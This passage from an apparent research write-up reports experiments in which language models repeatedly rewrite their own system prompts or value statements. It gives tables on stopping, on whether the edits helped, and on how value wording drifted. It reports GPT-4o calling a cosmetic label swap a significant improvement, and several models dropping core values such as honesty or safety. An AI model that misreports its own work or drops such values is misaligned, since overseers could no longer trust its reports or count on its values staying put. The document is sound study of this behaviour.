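| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3.6% |

Both Claude models stopped every time, usually within a few rounds. In several runs, Opus wrote, "Am I improving things, or rearranging deck chairs?" GPT-4o stopped in one run out of nine. Stroganov let one of the other eight continue to 101 versions, and it still did not stop. In the fiftieth version, GPT-4o kept the eight-section structure of the previous prompt and swapped labels such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded", but described the change as a significant improvement.

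To check whether such changes made any difference, Stroganov took questions that the models had used to test their new prompts and generated fresh answers to them with each of the old and new prompts. The same model, following the old prompt, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
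|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not reliably detect an effect from any of its changes in this sample, and GPT-5.1 more often made its answers worse. Most of the Claude models' gains came from their first prompt. Of their six later changes, two made their answers better, two made them worse and two made no difference. Across the models, a first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons, so even that improvement is doubtful. Gemini-3 Pro is missing because its developer had withdrawn the underlying model by then.

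In 631 notes from the runs with the goal of getting better, Stroganov also found no sign that any model allowed for chance differences between test answers. This is a practical obstacle to reform by reflection, because an agent that can't tell an improvement from random variation may keep editing forever, or stop without having found anything worth keeping. The Claude models did stop editing, but that doesn't show that they had reached a coherent set of preferences.

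### Whether their values stayed the same

The values the models wrote into their prompts were fairly stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in most of each model's nine runs, usually from the first prompt onwards. No model wrote a value that favoured deception, manipulation or seeking power. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped at least one of four core groups of values: honesty, helpfulness, safety, and admitting uncertainty.

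Some of these omissions came from simplification. In one run with the goal of being happier, Claude Sonnet cut a 269-word prompt to "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It reasoned that values produce behaviour and that instructions for applying them are unnecessary. The cut removed any explicit mention of helpfulness and looks like the value systematization that Ngo describes. Sonnet found no loss of ability in its own tests, but they could easily have missed a situation in which the deleted words mattered.

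Gemini-3 Pro behaved more like the train assistant. In one of its happiness runs, it adopted a series of personas and criticised each one before moving to the next. As the Weaver, it described enjoying tying ideas together, but then it wrote that a tapestry is dead and can't grow, and became the Gardener. It then described the Gardener's responsibilities as a burden and became the Resonator, and after that the Prism. It repeatedly returned to personas it had criticised, and was the Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19 and the Gardener in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20.

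If each change expressed a preference for the new persona over the old one, Gemini's preferences about what to be were circular, and it used more rounds of testing each time it repeated the cycle. But the instruction to create a happier version of itself may have encouraged it to find fault with whatever it had just written, so its criticisms are weak evidence that it had stable preferences between the personas.

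The apparent stability of the other models' values also has a simple explanation, which is that the same trained system wrote every version of a model's prompts. Stroganov's models could change their prompts but not their weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to any prompt. For five of the six models, he could compare the final prompts with values that the model stated without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own original values than to those of any other model. The models may have been writing down tendencies that training had already given them. Their behaviour is weak evidence of what a system would do if its edits changed the part of it that evaluates edits, which is the case that the theorems about goal preservation concern.

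Consistent wording is limited evidence of how a model will act. GPT-4o kept the language of its core values through 100 rewrites, but the sampled changes it did make had no detectable effect on its answers, and it could have dropped some of that language with as little effect. To find out whether a model's values had lasted, researchers would have to test what it did in situations where those values required different actions.

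### Agents that revise the values they were given

Values written into a prompt can still affect what a model does. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short value statements based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. "Openness" encouraged bold changes, "conservation" encouraged reusing proven approaches, and others emphasised self-enhancement or self-transcendence. One control group received no value statement, and another received unrelated text of similar length.

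The agents used Claude Opus 5 to improve a program over 15 sessions. In the main experiment, the agents could not change their values. One task, from a programming contest, required the program to draw a polygon under certain constraints. Every program from an agent with openness values scored higher than every program from an agent with conservation values. The openness agents' programs all used flexible searches over the cells of a grid, while the conservation agents' programs all adjusted the shape column by column.

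Liang and colleagues then repeated this task but let the agents edit their value statements. They ran each version ten times.

| Starting values | Average score, values fixed | Average score, values editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Unrelated text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
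| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

When agents could revise their values, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages fell from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Agents that started with conservation values scored higher, and those that started with openness values scored lower. Only these two changes were statistically significant, and the conservation result only barely. The average across all six groups hardly changed, from 548,253 to 546,284.

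The scores don't establish that the agents reflected on conflicting values and moved towards a shared view, because programs built under different values can perform equally well. Liang and colleagues' preliminary reading of the edited statements found that most had grown to several times their original length and become highly specific to the task, which suggests another explanation. An agent that starts by preferring proven approaches and ends with detailed advice about drawing polygons may have changed what it values, or it may have used the space for its values to store tips. Researchers would need to give the agent a new task to tell the difference, which Liang and colleagues did not do.
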